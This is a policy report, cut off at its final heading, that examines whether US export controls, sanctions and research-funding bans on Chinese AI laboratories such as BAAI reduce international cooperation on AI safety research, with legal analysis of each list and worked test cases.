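# Do sanctions and blacklists of AI laboratories reduce international cooperation on AI safety research?

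## The blacklists, the listed laboratories and the question

On 25 March 2025 the United States Department of Commerce added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to export controlled American goods, software or technology to an organisation on the list needs a licence. BAAI, a research institute founded in 2018, builds AI models and releases them for anyone to download. The heads of several Chinese AI companies have appeared at its annual conference in Beijing. It has also taken part in international dialogues on AI safety, where researchers from China and the West discuss how to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

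Since 2019 the US government has put many Chinese AI companies, universities and research institutes on lists that restrict trade, funding or business dealings. This report calls putting an organisation on any such list "listing". The main reason officials give for it is to keep American technology away from China's armed forces. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and the Chinese government say it damages cooperation between scientists. If that is true of AI safety research, both countries have something to lose, because an AI system built badly in one country can harm people in the other.

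### The grounds for listing BAAI, and its reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, gave its formal grounds in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), the rule that put the listing into force. It made one joint finding about BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company with an office on the same floor. The Bureau wrote that both had acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization", and had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence purposes. The finding does not specify which of the two developed the models and which the chips.

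The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release of the same day, *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), contains a weaker charge than building models for defence. In it, the Bureau accused a group of twelve organisations, including BAAI and six subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur, of developing advanced AI, supercomputers and AI chips for Chinese users with close ties to the military-industrial complex.

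The Bureau published no evidence for either version. The legal standard for an addition is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", but the rule gives no such facts about BAAI and names no model, chip, contract or military customer. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury decides which organisations are listed. It can add an organisation by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. The law exempts the whole procedure from advance notice and public comment.

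BAAI replied within a day. It said it was "shocked" that a private non-profit institution was on the list, and called the decision wrong and without any factual basis (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It also described its results as open to the world and said it had released around 200 models, with nearly 600 million downloads (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*). In the same statement, BAAI said it had actively joined international dialogues on AI safety, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

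The models are evidence that BAAI publishes a great deal, but they do not establish whether it also worked for the armed forces, since a military user can download an open model as easily as a civilian can. The statement, as Chen and Cheng report it, does not mention BAAI's customers or purchases either, so an outsider cannot settle the dispute from the public record. But the effect on cooperation does not depend on settling it, because foreign partners have to decide what to do about a listed institute whether or not the listing is justified.

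### The lists and who is on them

Four American lists are relevant. The Entity List restricts exports to the organisations on it. The Treasury's Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list bars Americans from almost all dealings, including services, with the people and organisations on it. The defence department's annual Section 1260H list covers "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Research funded by the department may not involve collaboration with the foreign research institutions on its Section 1286 list.

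The stated grounds for blacklisting vary by list and by year. SenseTime and Megvii, which make image-recognition software, joined the Entity List in October 2019 alongside police bureaus in Xinjiang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) ties them to the repression and high-technology surveillance of Uighurs and other Muslim minorities, and does not mention the military. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the list had been used against companies over human rights alone. A January 2025 rule in the Federal Register (2025) lists Zhipu AI, a developer of large language models, and nine related companies for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. Zhipu AI said that the decision had no basis in fact and that it had all the core technology it needed, as Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu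 AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

The grounds for a 1260H listing can be even weaker. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Alibaba and Baidu for indirect affiliation with the commission that supervises state-owned assets and for affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The law firm WilmerHale counted 65 additions and 10 removals in that edition, in *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026).

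The 1286 list reached 130 institutions in July 2026. *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026), a report on the website of CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion council, puts the number of Chinese institutions at 88. Kharon, an American company that researches sanctions risk, reports that the list began with institutions close to the defence industry and spread to civilian universities in 2025. Kharon also provides some of the public evidence that the government leaves out. It reports that a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took part in research on hypersonic weapons while the university and the laboratory kept up joint institutes and research ties with American partners. The university names in the table come from the University of Pittsburgh's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, a copy of the list that the university's compliance office compiled.

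| Organisation | Field | List | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | Telecommunications, AI chips | Entity List | 2019 | Baker McKenzie |
| SenseTime, Megvii | Image recognition | Entity List | 9 October 2019 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Zhipu AI | Language models | Entity List | 16 January 2025 | Federal Register |
| BAAI | AI research, open models | Entity List | 25 March 2025 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
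| Alibaba, Baidu | Internet services, language models | 1260H | In the edition of June 2026 | Department of Defense |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University | Research universities | 1286 | Added July 2026 | Kharon |
| Beihang University, Harbin Institute of Technology, University of Science and Technology of China | Research universities | 1286 | In the edition of July 2026 | University of Pittsburgh |
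| Center for International Security and Strategy, Tsinghua University | Security policy, including AI | 1286 | In the edition of July 2026 | University of Pittsburgh |

Neither BAAI nor Tsinghua University as a whole is on the 1286 list, although Tsinghua is one of China's main centres of AI research. The only Tsinghua body listed is a policy centre that held dialogues on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Munich in February 2026. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese-language collection on the misuse of AI by non-state actors, describes these dialogues.

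### AI safety research and the forms of cooperation

AI safety research is work on making AI systems behave as their developers intend and on finding out in advance whether they could do serious damage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers only the technical part, meaning research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar fields that aims to make AI systems safer or to supply methods for governing them. Technical safety research includes tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and technical means of checking whether a country or company keeps an agreement about AI.

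AI safety research is hard to separate from other AI research. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer, which can make it both safer and more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give this overlap as a reason for caution about cooperating with a rival, along with the risks that sensitive information leaks and that a partner plants a hidden weakness in jointly built software. A government might accept less safety cooperation to avoid such risks, so evidence of a loss would not by itself show that a listing was a mistake. The overlap also means that a restriction on AI research in general will affect some safety research, even if its drafters did not intend it to.

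Cooperation on this work takes four forms for which there is something to examine:

- Researchers write papers together and meet at conferences.
- Companies and national bodies agree on technical standards, such as common methods for testing a system.
- Institutes in two countries carry out joint evaluations, testing the same AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards.
- Scientists and policy specialists hold dialogues outside official diplomacy. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* are the best-known series, with signatories such as Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

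Across these forms, Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination from collaboration, and use "cooperation" to cover both. In coordination, several parties acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals independently and in parallel, whereas in collaboration they pursue shared goals jointly. They cite the Seoul Ministerial Statement as an example of coordination, because ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intent to guide AI towards good uses without undertaking any joint work. Their example of collaboration is a joint testing exercise by the American and British AI safety institutes. They concede that scholars disagree on how to use these terms.

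By this definition, a joint paper or joint evaluation is collaboration, and a dialogue that ends in a common statement is coordination. A standard has elements of both, since delegates draft it together and each country then applies it on its own. The difference matters for blacklisting because a joint test may require one side to hand over software or technical data, the kind of transfer that export controls govern, whereas a common statement requires little more than a willingness to meet. The law therefore probably restricts collaboration more than coordination, although caution and resentment can affect either.

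The two governments had little cooperation to lose. Bucknall and colleagues record an official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. They describe intergovernmental efforts as far more limited than those in universities and industry. Most of the contact that a listing could disrupt therefore involves universities, companies and institutes, which are the kinds of organizations on the lists.

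### Three claims inside the question

Within weeks of BAAI's listing The Wire China (2025) reported that it was set to make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks. That was a forecast, and so was BAAI's own complaint about damage to global cooperation, which it made the day after the decision. To test the forecast one has to take it apart, because it joins three claims, each of which can be true or false:

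1. Listing makes people withdraw from contact with the listed organisation.
2. The withdrawal reaches work on AI safety.
3. Other partners or other channels do not make up the loss.

The US government has treated listing as an obstacle to research. In the January 2025 rule that added Zhipu AI to the Entity List, Commerce also removed three Indian nuclear research bodies, partly to lower barriers to joint research and scientific cooperation. But nuclear research depends on controlled equipment more than a paper on AI safety usually does. In an early AI case, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began to review a joint project with SenseTime as soon as the company was listed in October 2019, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by WorldECR (2019). Reviewing a project falls short of withdrawing from it, and it is unclear whether the university was acting to obey a rule or to protect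 its reputation.

A formal restriction forbids an act through a law, licence rule or funding condition. Informal withdrawal means ending or avoiding contact that no rule forbids, out of caution, cost or fear for reputation. Some foreigners reportedly kept away from BAAI's events in this way. When an organisation withdraws because it applies a rule more widely than the rule reaches, this is usually called over-compliance. The 1260H list encourages informal withdrawal. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China (2026) that the list had very limited material consequences for the companies on it for the moment, but the same article describes it as a signal to universities. Withdrawal can also start on the Chinese side. After BAAI's listing, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman promised "necessary measures" to defend Chinese firms, as TRT World reported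 in *US targets China's AI and tech firms in latest trade restrictions*. If the listed side or its national bodies pull out in response to a listing, this is called counter-withdrawal.

Even a complete withdrawal may leave safety research unaffected. If an American university drops a project on face recognition with SenseTime, the study of dangerous AI behaviour loses little or nothing. BAAI is a more serious case because of its part in the safety dialogues, and the Tsinghua policy centre is more serious still because its work includes dialogue on AI and security. A listing can directly end no more safety cooperation than the organisation had with foreign partners beforehand. It may also cause indirect losses if foreign researchers grow wary of Chinese partners in general.

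Replacement is the hardest of the three to judge, because it may happen far from the listed organisation. A foreign researcher who stops working with BAAI may find a co-author at an unlisted university, or may keep using BAAI's open models without any contact. Dialogues can also continue through other hosts. More than a year after BAAI's listing, Yao, Bengio and others met in London in 2026 and signed a joint declaration, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). But these substitutes can be worse than what they replace, because a researcher who only downloads a model cannot see how its developers tested it, and signing a declaration does not commit anyone to joint experiments.

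## What each list forbids researchers and event organisers to do

Researchers who avoid a listed laboratory may be obeying a rule or may only be cautious, and we can't tell which without knowing what the rules forbid. The United States has two kinds of rules. Export controls and sanctions apply regardless of who funds the work. Funding conditions apply only to people and universities that take federal money, but they cover activities that export law does not, including writing an ordinary scientific paper with a colleague abroad.

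### The Entity List

The entries for the University of Science and Technology of China and several institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences show how strict the list's licence requirement can be. George Mason University's *Additional Restrictions Placed on Universities in China* (2024) tells staff that they need a licence to share any item "subject to" the Commerce Department's export regulations with these institutions, even if they could send it to other recipients in China without one. Commerce reviews the applications with a presumption of denial. Whether a researcher can share a piece of software therefore depends mostly on whether the regulations cover it, and showing that it is harmless helps little.

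Goods, software and technology are "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations if they are in the United States, if they are of American origin anywhere in the world, or, in some cases, if a foreign manufacturer made them with American parts or know-how. "Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. ChinaFile's *The U.S. Recently Erected a New Hurdle to U.S.-China Academic Cooperation* points out that the regulations cover oral and visual transfers of technology to a foreign organisation as well as electronic ones.

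A transfer can count as an export even when nothing leaves the country. If a researcher in Boston shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the country of the colleague's latest citizenship or permanent residence. The rule depends on nationality, not employer, so it does not make every Chinese doctoral student in America a listed party. A visitor still on the payroll of a listed institute is a harder case. Whatever the visitor learns may reach the institute, so a cautious university will treat sharing with the visitor as sharing with the institute.

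Two exclusions keep most academic research outside the regulations:

- **Published information** is open to the public without limits on passing it further, for example in a journal, at a conference that the interested public can attend, or on an open website. The definition also covers a manuscript that an author sends to co-authors, editors, reviewers or conference organisers, at home or abroad, with the intention of making it public if they accept it.
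- **Fundamental research** is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Software and technology that arise from it are outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them.

The exclusions are partly practical, since a licence rule cannot stop BAAI from obtaining material it can download. They also reflect a policy that President Reagan set in a 1985 directive and later administrations reaffirmed. Under it, the government leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and classifies what it needs to keep secret.

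The exclusions cover the results of research but not everything that goes into it. If a company lends an unreleased model to an open university project, the model remains subject to the regulations, although the project's findings are not. The findings lose this protection if a sponsor can veto publication, but not if the sponsor only has a short review to protect a patent or catch proprietary details.

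The Entity List restricts transfers of items, so it does not in itself forbid anyone to meet, host, pay or advise a listed organisation. For example, a conference organiser in the United States can register a BAAI employee for an open event. Separate export rules forbid Americans to assist certain weapons programmes and military intelligence users, even without exporting anything. The listing of Huawei led the Commerce Department to write an exemption for work on technical standards.

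How far a listing extends to an organisation's subsidiaries is less settled. In September 2025 Commerce introduced an "Affiliates Rule", which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Commerce suspended the rule within weeks, according to the *November 2025 Update* (2025) from COGR, an association of research universities. The suspension was to last a year, so a laboratory's spin-off companies could come back under the rule without any new decision about them.

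### The Specially Designated Nationals list

The Treasury's list forbids far more than the Entity List. It bans dealings and services, and a designation also freezes all the organisation's property within American jurisdiction, according to National Law Review's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* (2026). The ban can make it an offence to do things that the Entity List allows, such as teaching a private course, advising on an experiment, or selling a conference place to someone who represents a listed laboratory. The Chinese AI companies and universities discussed so far are on other lists, but moving them to this one would almost completely change how foreign scientists could deal with them.

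Publishing is partly exempt from sanctions. The main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars the president from regulating the import or export of information and informational materials, such as publications and films. An American may therefore send a published paper to a designated laboratory or receive one from it. The Treasury applies the exemption only to works that are already finished, not to services that create or improve them.

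In 2003 the US Treasury told IEEE, an American engineering society that publishes journals, that it needed a licence to edit papers by authors in Iran. In 2004 the Treasury accepted that IEEE's peer review and editing needed no licence, and after publishers sued, it issued general licences for publishing and joint writing with people in Iran, Cuba and Sudan. But each general licence applies to only one sanctions programme. Where a programme has no such licence, lawyers can still disagree about whether an American may write a new paper with a laboratory designated under it. The Treasury's view is that the exemption does not cover writing the paper, because the paper does not yet exist.

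### The 1260H list

The list of "Chinese military companies" (the 1260H list) restricts what the defence department buys. Since 30 June 2026 the department may not sign contracts with listed companies, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy their goods or services through third parties either, with an exception for components. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) warns of wider risks for government contractors, their vendors, and companies whose lobbying firms also represent a listed company. It adds that a 1260H listing makes the Treasury more likely to put a company on a separate list that restricts American investment.

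Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) describes the June 2026 edition of the list as part of a steady expansion, with additions in AI, robotics and semiconductors. The procurement rules do not stop an American scientist from writing a paper with someone at Alibaba or Baidu, and the list restricts research only if another agency uses it in its own rules.

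### The 1286 list and defence money

The Section 1286 list applies directly to research. Since fiscal year 2026 began on 1 October 2025, the defence department has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves collaboration with an organisation on the latest edition. According to the department's introduction to the list, the bar applies to grants, contracts and any other assistance to universities, and covers the use of a listed organisation's equipment as well as joint research. AAU, an association of leading research universities, traces the bar to the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The act for 2026 continues a further restriction on funding where an individual receives support from a listed institution.

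The export regulations exempt open fundamental research, but openness gives a project no protection under the 1286 list. Nazak Nikakhtar, a trade lawyer and former Commerce Department official, told Kharon that the two Pentagon lists impose narrower duties than the Entity List does. That is true for a company that sells chips, but the 1286 list is stricter than the Entity List for a professor with a defence grant who wants to publish with a Chinese colleague.

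The edition of 23 July 2026 added more than 25 institutions in China, Russia and Iran, by the University of Illinois's count. They include Shandong University and two important centres of AI research, Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The list also contains the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, but not Peking University or Zhejiang University. The academy's own entry names the academy "and select affiliates" and then gives ten of them, so it is unclear whether the bar on the academy extends to its other institutes, such as the Institute of Automation in Beijing, which works on AI.

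It is also unclear whose employees the rules cover. After describing the bar on assistance to universities, the department adds that it "extends to all employees of such institutions". Kharon takes this to mean staff at the American universities that receive the money. T-invariant's *New “Undesirables”*, an article in an outlet that covers Russian science, suggests that it may mean staff at the listed institutions. Kharon's reading fits the passage better, since the passage calls American universities "institutions" and the listed organisations "entities". The difference has little practical effect, because the department separately warns researchers that working with anyone affiliated with a listed entity is a compliance risk and may harm their eligibility for federal funding. T-invariant also finds it unclear whether a forbidden collaboration would cost the university only that project's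 funding or put all its defence funding at risk.

The department has begun to enforce the bar. In August 2026 it gave 30 universities two weeks to review their ties with listed institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). On 19 October it announced that the reviews had led to more than 80 "termination-related actions", according to Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026). The department acknowledges that some of these actions concerned organisations not on the list in its statement, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026).

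Some of the ties did not involve research. *US colleges scale back cooperation with Chinese institutions after Pentagon's push* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Virginia Tech is closing a joint undergraduate programme with Xidian University sooner than planned. Virginia Tech had already decided in 2025 to wind the programme down, and the audit brought the closure forward. Teaching undergraduates is not fundamental research, so the department's questions evidently went beyond what the funding bar covers.

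### The National Science Foundation's planned ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for a large share of academic computer science in the United States, so its rules may matter more to AI safety research than the Pentagon's. On 8 July 2026 it announced its own ban in a letter to the research community, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. The law firm Steptoe describes the terms in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* (2026). An organisation may not use NSF money for research in collaboration with a restricted entity or its employees. Senior researchers on an award may not hold a post at a restricted entity or receive research support from one. The university and the researchers must certify that they meet these terms when they apply.

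NSF's plan would apply the same research ban to everyone on twelve government lists, by Ohio State University's count. Different laws created these lists for different purposes, and the University of California, San Francisco reminds its staff that their legal effects differ. The 1260H list has so far concerned purchasing, but under the plan it would stop a scientist from using an NSF award to write a paper with Alibaba's researchers. The Pentagon's research list does not name BAAI, but the ban would presumably cover it through Commerce's lists.

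Accounts of the plan's reach differ. *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*, the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of a report in *Science*, describes the plan as banning work with nearly all Chinese research institutions and ending NSF's earlier attempt to weigh the risks of such work against its benefits. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *General Research Security Requirements* stresses that the plan applies to those named on the lists, not to whole countries. If that is right, an American professor could keep working with any Chinese university that is not on any of the twelve lists.

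Until NSF writes the ban into its application rules or award terms, a researcher who holds an NSF grant and works with BAAI probably breaks no NSF rule. The letter contains no effective date, but NSF has given fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, as its target. Rebecca Kaiser, who is responsible for research security strategy at NSF, said the agency intended to implement the policy next year, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Federal Research Agencies Tighten Safeguards Against Foreign Interference*. The University of Kentucky still called the policy "forthcoming" in a reminder sent some time after 4 August.

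Lawyers and universities are already unsure what "collaboration" will mean. Steptoe notes that NSF left the term undefined, and advises clients to review joint papers, visiting scholars, shared data and projects with many partners, since these may count. It also says it is unclear whether existing awards are affected. RPI goes further and tells researchers to assume that collaboration includes co-authoring a paper that arises from NSF-funded work, and sharing software or unpublished results as part of a joint project.

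A university that knowingly or recklessly makes a false certification may face penalties under the False Claims Act, the federal law against defrauding the government, and Steptoe warns that whistleblowers can start such cases. Military Times reports that in August 2026 Ohio State University agreed to pay $2.1 million to settle civil allegations that it had not disclosed employees' ties to Chinese institutions on NASA and NSF projects.

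A bill before the US Congress would write a similar ban into law for federal research agencies generally. It defines collaboration to include personnel exchanges, visiting appointments and the joint supervision of students, and each agency's head could add other arrangements. This would settle some of the doubts about NSF's wording, mostly in favour of the stricter reading.

### The measures of October 2026

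Two further American measures became public on 19 October 2026. Neither regulates research directly.

A Department of Homeland Security order dated 24 July bars civilian federal agencies from buying products made by the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. International Business Times UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that agencies must also remove these products from their systems, and that the same rules apply to other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models. The department cited data security, fearing that information typed in by officials could reach the Chinese state and that the models could contain malware, according to The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*. The order covers only DeepSeek, its affiliates and what others have built with its models, although China's commerce ministry described it as an order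 against AI products from Chinese companies in general, in a statement carried in Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

University researchers can still download and study DeepSeek's models, but the order could hinder safety testing inside the government. A civilian federal laboratory would apparently need an exception to test a DeepSeek model on its own systems. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) describes a procedure for exceptions, with written requests due within 60 days of the order's issue. Counted from 24 July, that period ended in September, before the public notice appeared.

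The other measure is a set of sanctions over trade secrets, which the State Department imposed on five Chinese organisations linked to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted of stealing AI trade secrets. They include his company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that gave it seed capital, as the Associated Press reported in Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions rest on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). The government had used that act only once before, and never against Chinese entities.

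The targets are a company and its backers, not research institutes, so the direct effect on safety research is probably close to zero. An American scientist who advised a MiraclePlus company would have to take more care. When the government freezes an organisation's assets, it also freezes the assets of any company in which that organisation owns at least half, but a start-up programme usually takes a much smaller stake.

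China's reply could affect more people. A week later, its commerce ministry published draft rules on foreign organisations that infringe Chinese trade secrets. Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026) reports that the rules would let the ministry bar these organisations' staff from entering China or restrict their work permits. The draft is open for comment until 24 November 2026. If the ministry applied the entry ban to an American AI company, that company's researchers could no longer attend meetings in China.

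### Rules in Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Union's export rules exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, much as the American rules do. The EU rules are narrower, however, because they mainly control specified sensitive goods and technology and have no close equivalent of an Entity List entry that requires a licence for everything sent to one institute. In 2024, EU governments adopted a non-binding recommendation that universities assess the security risks of foreign partners.

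Britain also exempts basic research and public information from its export controls, but the government can intervene in particular cases. In September 2026 it ordered universities to stop working with the China General Technology Research Institute, which the security services believe is a front for espionage, according to Military Times. Beijing denied the allegation. Australia's foreign minister can cancel universities' agreements with foreign governments and some foreign universities. In 2026 the minister ended a joint college of the Australian National University and Shandong University on national security grounds, Times Higher Education reports.

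Researchers in these countries must also comply with American export controls, which still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. A scientist in London who sends private software of American origin to BAAI needs an American licence, just as a scientist in California would.

### Six test cases

The table applies the American rules to six things a US researcher might want to do. The last column assumes that NSF's ban takes effect as announced and that the award pays for the work.

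| Act | No federal money | Defence grant | NSF award under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking at an open BAAI event | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Writing an open interpretability paper with BAAI | Allowed | Not forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sending BAAI unpublished evaluation code | Allowed if meant for publication, otherwise needs a licence | Same | Forbidden as part of joint work |
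| Giving BAAI non-public model weights | Needs a licence | Needs a licence | Forbidden as part of joint work |
| Reviewing a Huawei paper for a journal | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Writing an open paper with Shanghai Jiao Tong | Allowed | Forbidden if the grant pays for the work | Forbidden |

A researcher can give a talk at an open BAAI conference, about work that is public or soon will be, without transferring anything the export regulations cover. Private conversation is riskier. If an engineer from an AI company explains an unpublished training method to BAAI staff over dinner, that is an oral transfer of technology to a listed organisation. Export law allows BAAI to pay the speaker's fare, but NSF's plan would forbid senior researchers to accept "research support" from a restricted entity, and a university lawyer might be unsure whether a plane ticket counts.

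Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. Much of it can use models that anyone can download, including BAAI's own, so an American and a BAAI researcher could write an interpretability paper together without a licence. They may exchange drafts and working code as long as they intend to publish them. If they studied a private model that belonged to the American's employer, its internals would be an input to the research and would need a licence. BAAI is not on the 1286 list, so the defence funding bar does not apply, but the defence department also reviews applicants' foreign ties case by case and could count the paper against its author.

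**Evaluation code.** Evaluators often keep their test questions secret, because a developer who has seen them can train a model to pass. Code kept secret for this reason doesn't qualify for the exclusions for published information and fundamental research. If the American team posted the code online, BAAI could lawfully use it, but the test would lose much of its value. A lawyer could reasonably argue that a team still intends to publish its code if it plans to release it in a year, once the test has served its purpose. An export-control office would want that plan in writing before anyone sent a file, and might still refuse.

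Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025 Commerce created a specific export control for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Lawyers can still argue about whether weights are software, technology or neither. The difference between software and technology hardly matters for BAAI, because the licence requirement covers both, and few lawyers would advise a client to rely on weights being neither. Commerce would most likely refuse the licence.

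Letting BAAI's researchers query the model over the internet is legally different from giving them the weights. In advisory opinions since 2009, Commerce has treated the use of software on a remote computer as a service, not an export of the software. Members of Congress have tried to change this interpretation. While it stands, two laboratories can test a private model together without transferring its weights, if its owner agrees.

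When someone reviews a paper from Huawei, information travels mainly from Huawei to the reviewer, while the Entity List restricts what travels to Huawei. The reviewer's comments go back to Huawei, but they fall outside the regulations if they draw on open literature and the manuscript is meant for publication. A reviewer who included an employer's unpublished methods would need a licence. Researchers can also send their manuscripts to reviewers at Huawei, because the definition of published information expressly covers manuscripts sent to foreign reviewers. Whether peer review counts as a prohibited service would become a serious question only if Huawei were moved to the Treasury's list.

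A professor with a defence grant may not use it for new joint research with anyone who takes part on behalf of Shanghai Jiao Tong, because the bar refers to the most recent edition of the 1286 list and the university has been on the list since July 2026. Leaving the university's name off the paper would be a poor solution. Staff of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow told T-invariant that they had worked with Western universities in this way, as private researchers, and the outlet thinks the new wording may stop them.

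The text of the bar does not clearly forbid the joint paper if other money funds it, but the department's warning about individuals gives the professor a strong reason to refuse. Papers that report finished work seem safer. Virginia Tech told the Pentagon that its recent joint publications with Shandong University came from a collaboration that had ended in 2019, according to The Korea Times. The Pentagon then singled out seven universities for praise, including Virginia Tech.

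## Withdrawal that the law does not require

An American scientist can legally give a talk at an open BAAI conference, and one without a federal grant can legally write an open paper with BAAI's staff. Some will refuse anyway. If they refuse because of the listing, they are withdrawing informally, and we can't learn how common this is from the rules.

From the outside, informal withdrawal looks much the same as contact that ends for other reasons. A company that refuses to give BAAI its private model weights is obeying export regulations. A professor who drops a BAAI co-author once NSF's planned ban takes effect will be meeting a funder's condition. Researchers also lose interest in a partner for ordinary reasons, such as a project ending or another group becoming better at the subject. A lost contact therefore counts as informal withdrawal only if the law and the funder allowed the contact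 and it would probably have gone ahead without the listing. The last condition is hard to establish because few people disclose the invitations they decline.

Some of the ties that universities cut after the Pentagon ordered its review in August 2026 were with organisations that are not on its list. The funding bar did not cover those ties, but the universities were responding to a funder they depend on. This fits the definition of informal withdrawal, although it would be wrong to call it voluntary.

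Some informal withdrawal is not over-compliance. If a charity knows a meeting is legal but cancels it to please a donor, it is withdrawing informally, but it has not applied any rule more broadly than the law requires.

### Why a lawful meeting can cost too much

IEEE (2019), the American engineering society, warned its members that export violations can lead to large fines or prison. Because a conversation can count as a transfer, it is easy to break the rules without noticing. A workshop organiser can check every slide in advance, but not what engineers say to each other during breaks.

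Legal advice is expensive for small organisations. IEEE told members with questions to ask their employer's lawyers or their own. A large university has an export-control office to answer such questions, but a small non-profit must hire a law firm, which may charge almost as much to advise on a one-day workshop as on a long project.

An organisation also has to consider its standing with governments and donors. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, provide some evidence that contact with China now reduces individual scientists' funding. They matched 6,926 scientists in the United States who had each written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013 to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After 2019, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received on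 average 17.5% less federal funding a year than the comparison group, once other differences were accounted for. Because the study counts grants received, not applications, the gap could come from reluctant funders or from scientists who stopped applying. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to general tensions between the two countries and do not separate out the effect of the lists.

People also fear investigation, which can do harm even if it finds nothing wrong. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations of scientists' foreign ties by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their funding from the agency for several years as a direct result of these investigations.

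A small calculation shows how these costs can stop a lawful meeting. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a safety charity values a joint workshop with BAAI at $20,000, and expects these costs:

- Legal advice costs $8,000.
- There is a 1% chance of an official inquiry, which would take $300,000 in lawyers' fees and staff time. The expected cost is $3,000.
- There is a 2% chance that a donor cancels a $500,000 grant. The expected cost is $10,000.

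The total is $21,000, so the charity declines, even though the workshop is legal and will most likely cause no trouble. It might be worth far more than $20,000 to the rest of the world if it led to better tests for dangerous models. But the charity would bear all the risk and receive only a small part of that benefit, so declining can be sensible for the charity even when it is bad for safety research.

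The result depends on the legal bill. If the Commerce Department confirmed in writing that such workshops were lawful, the charity might spend only $1,000 on advice. The total would then fall to $14,000, and the workshop would go ahead. A large university with its own lawyers might hold the workshop even without that confirmation.

It also matters whether the charity has another possible partner. If it could hold a workshop worth $18,000 with an unlisted Chinese institute at no extra cost, more than $2,000 in added costs would be enough to make it leave BAAI. Safety research would lose very little from the switch, although BAAI would lose a partner. Informal withdrawal can therefore be common and still do limited damage if good substitutes exist.

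### The IEEE ban on Huawei reviewers

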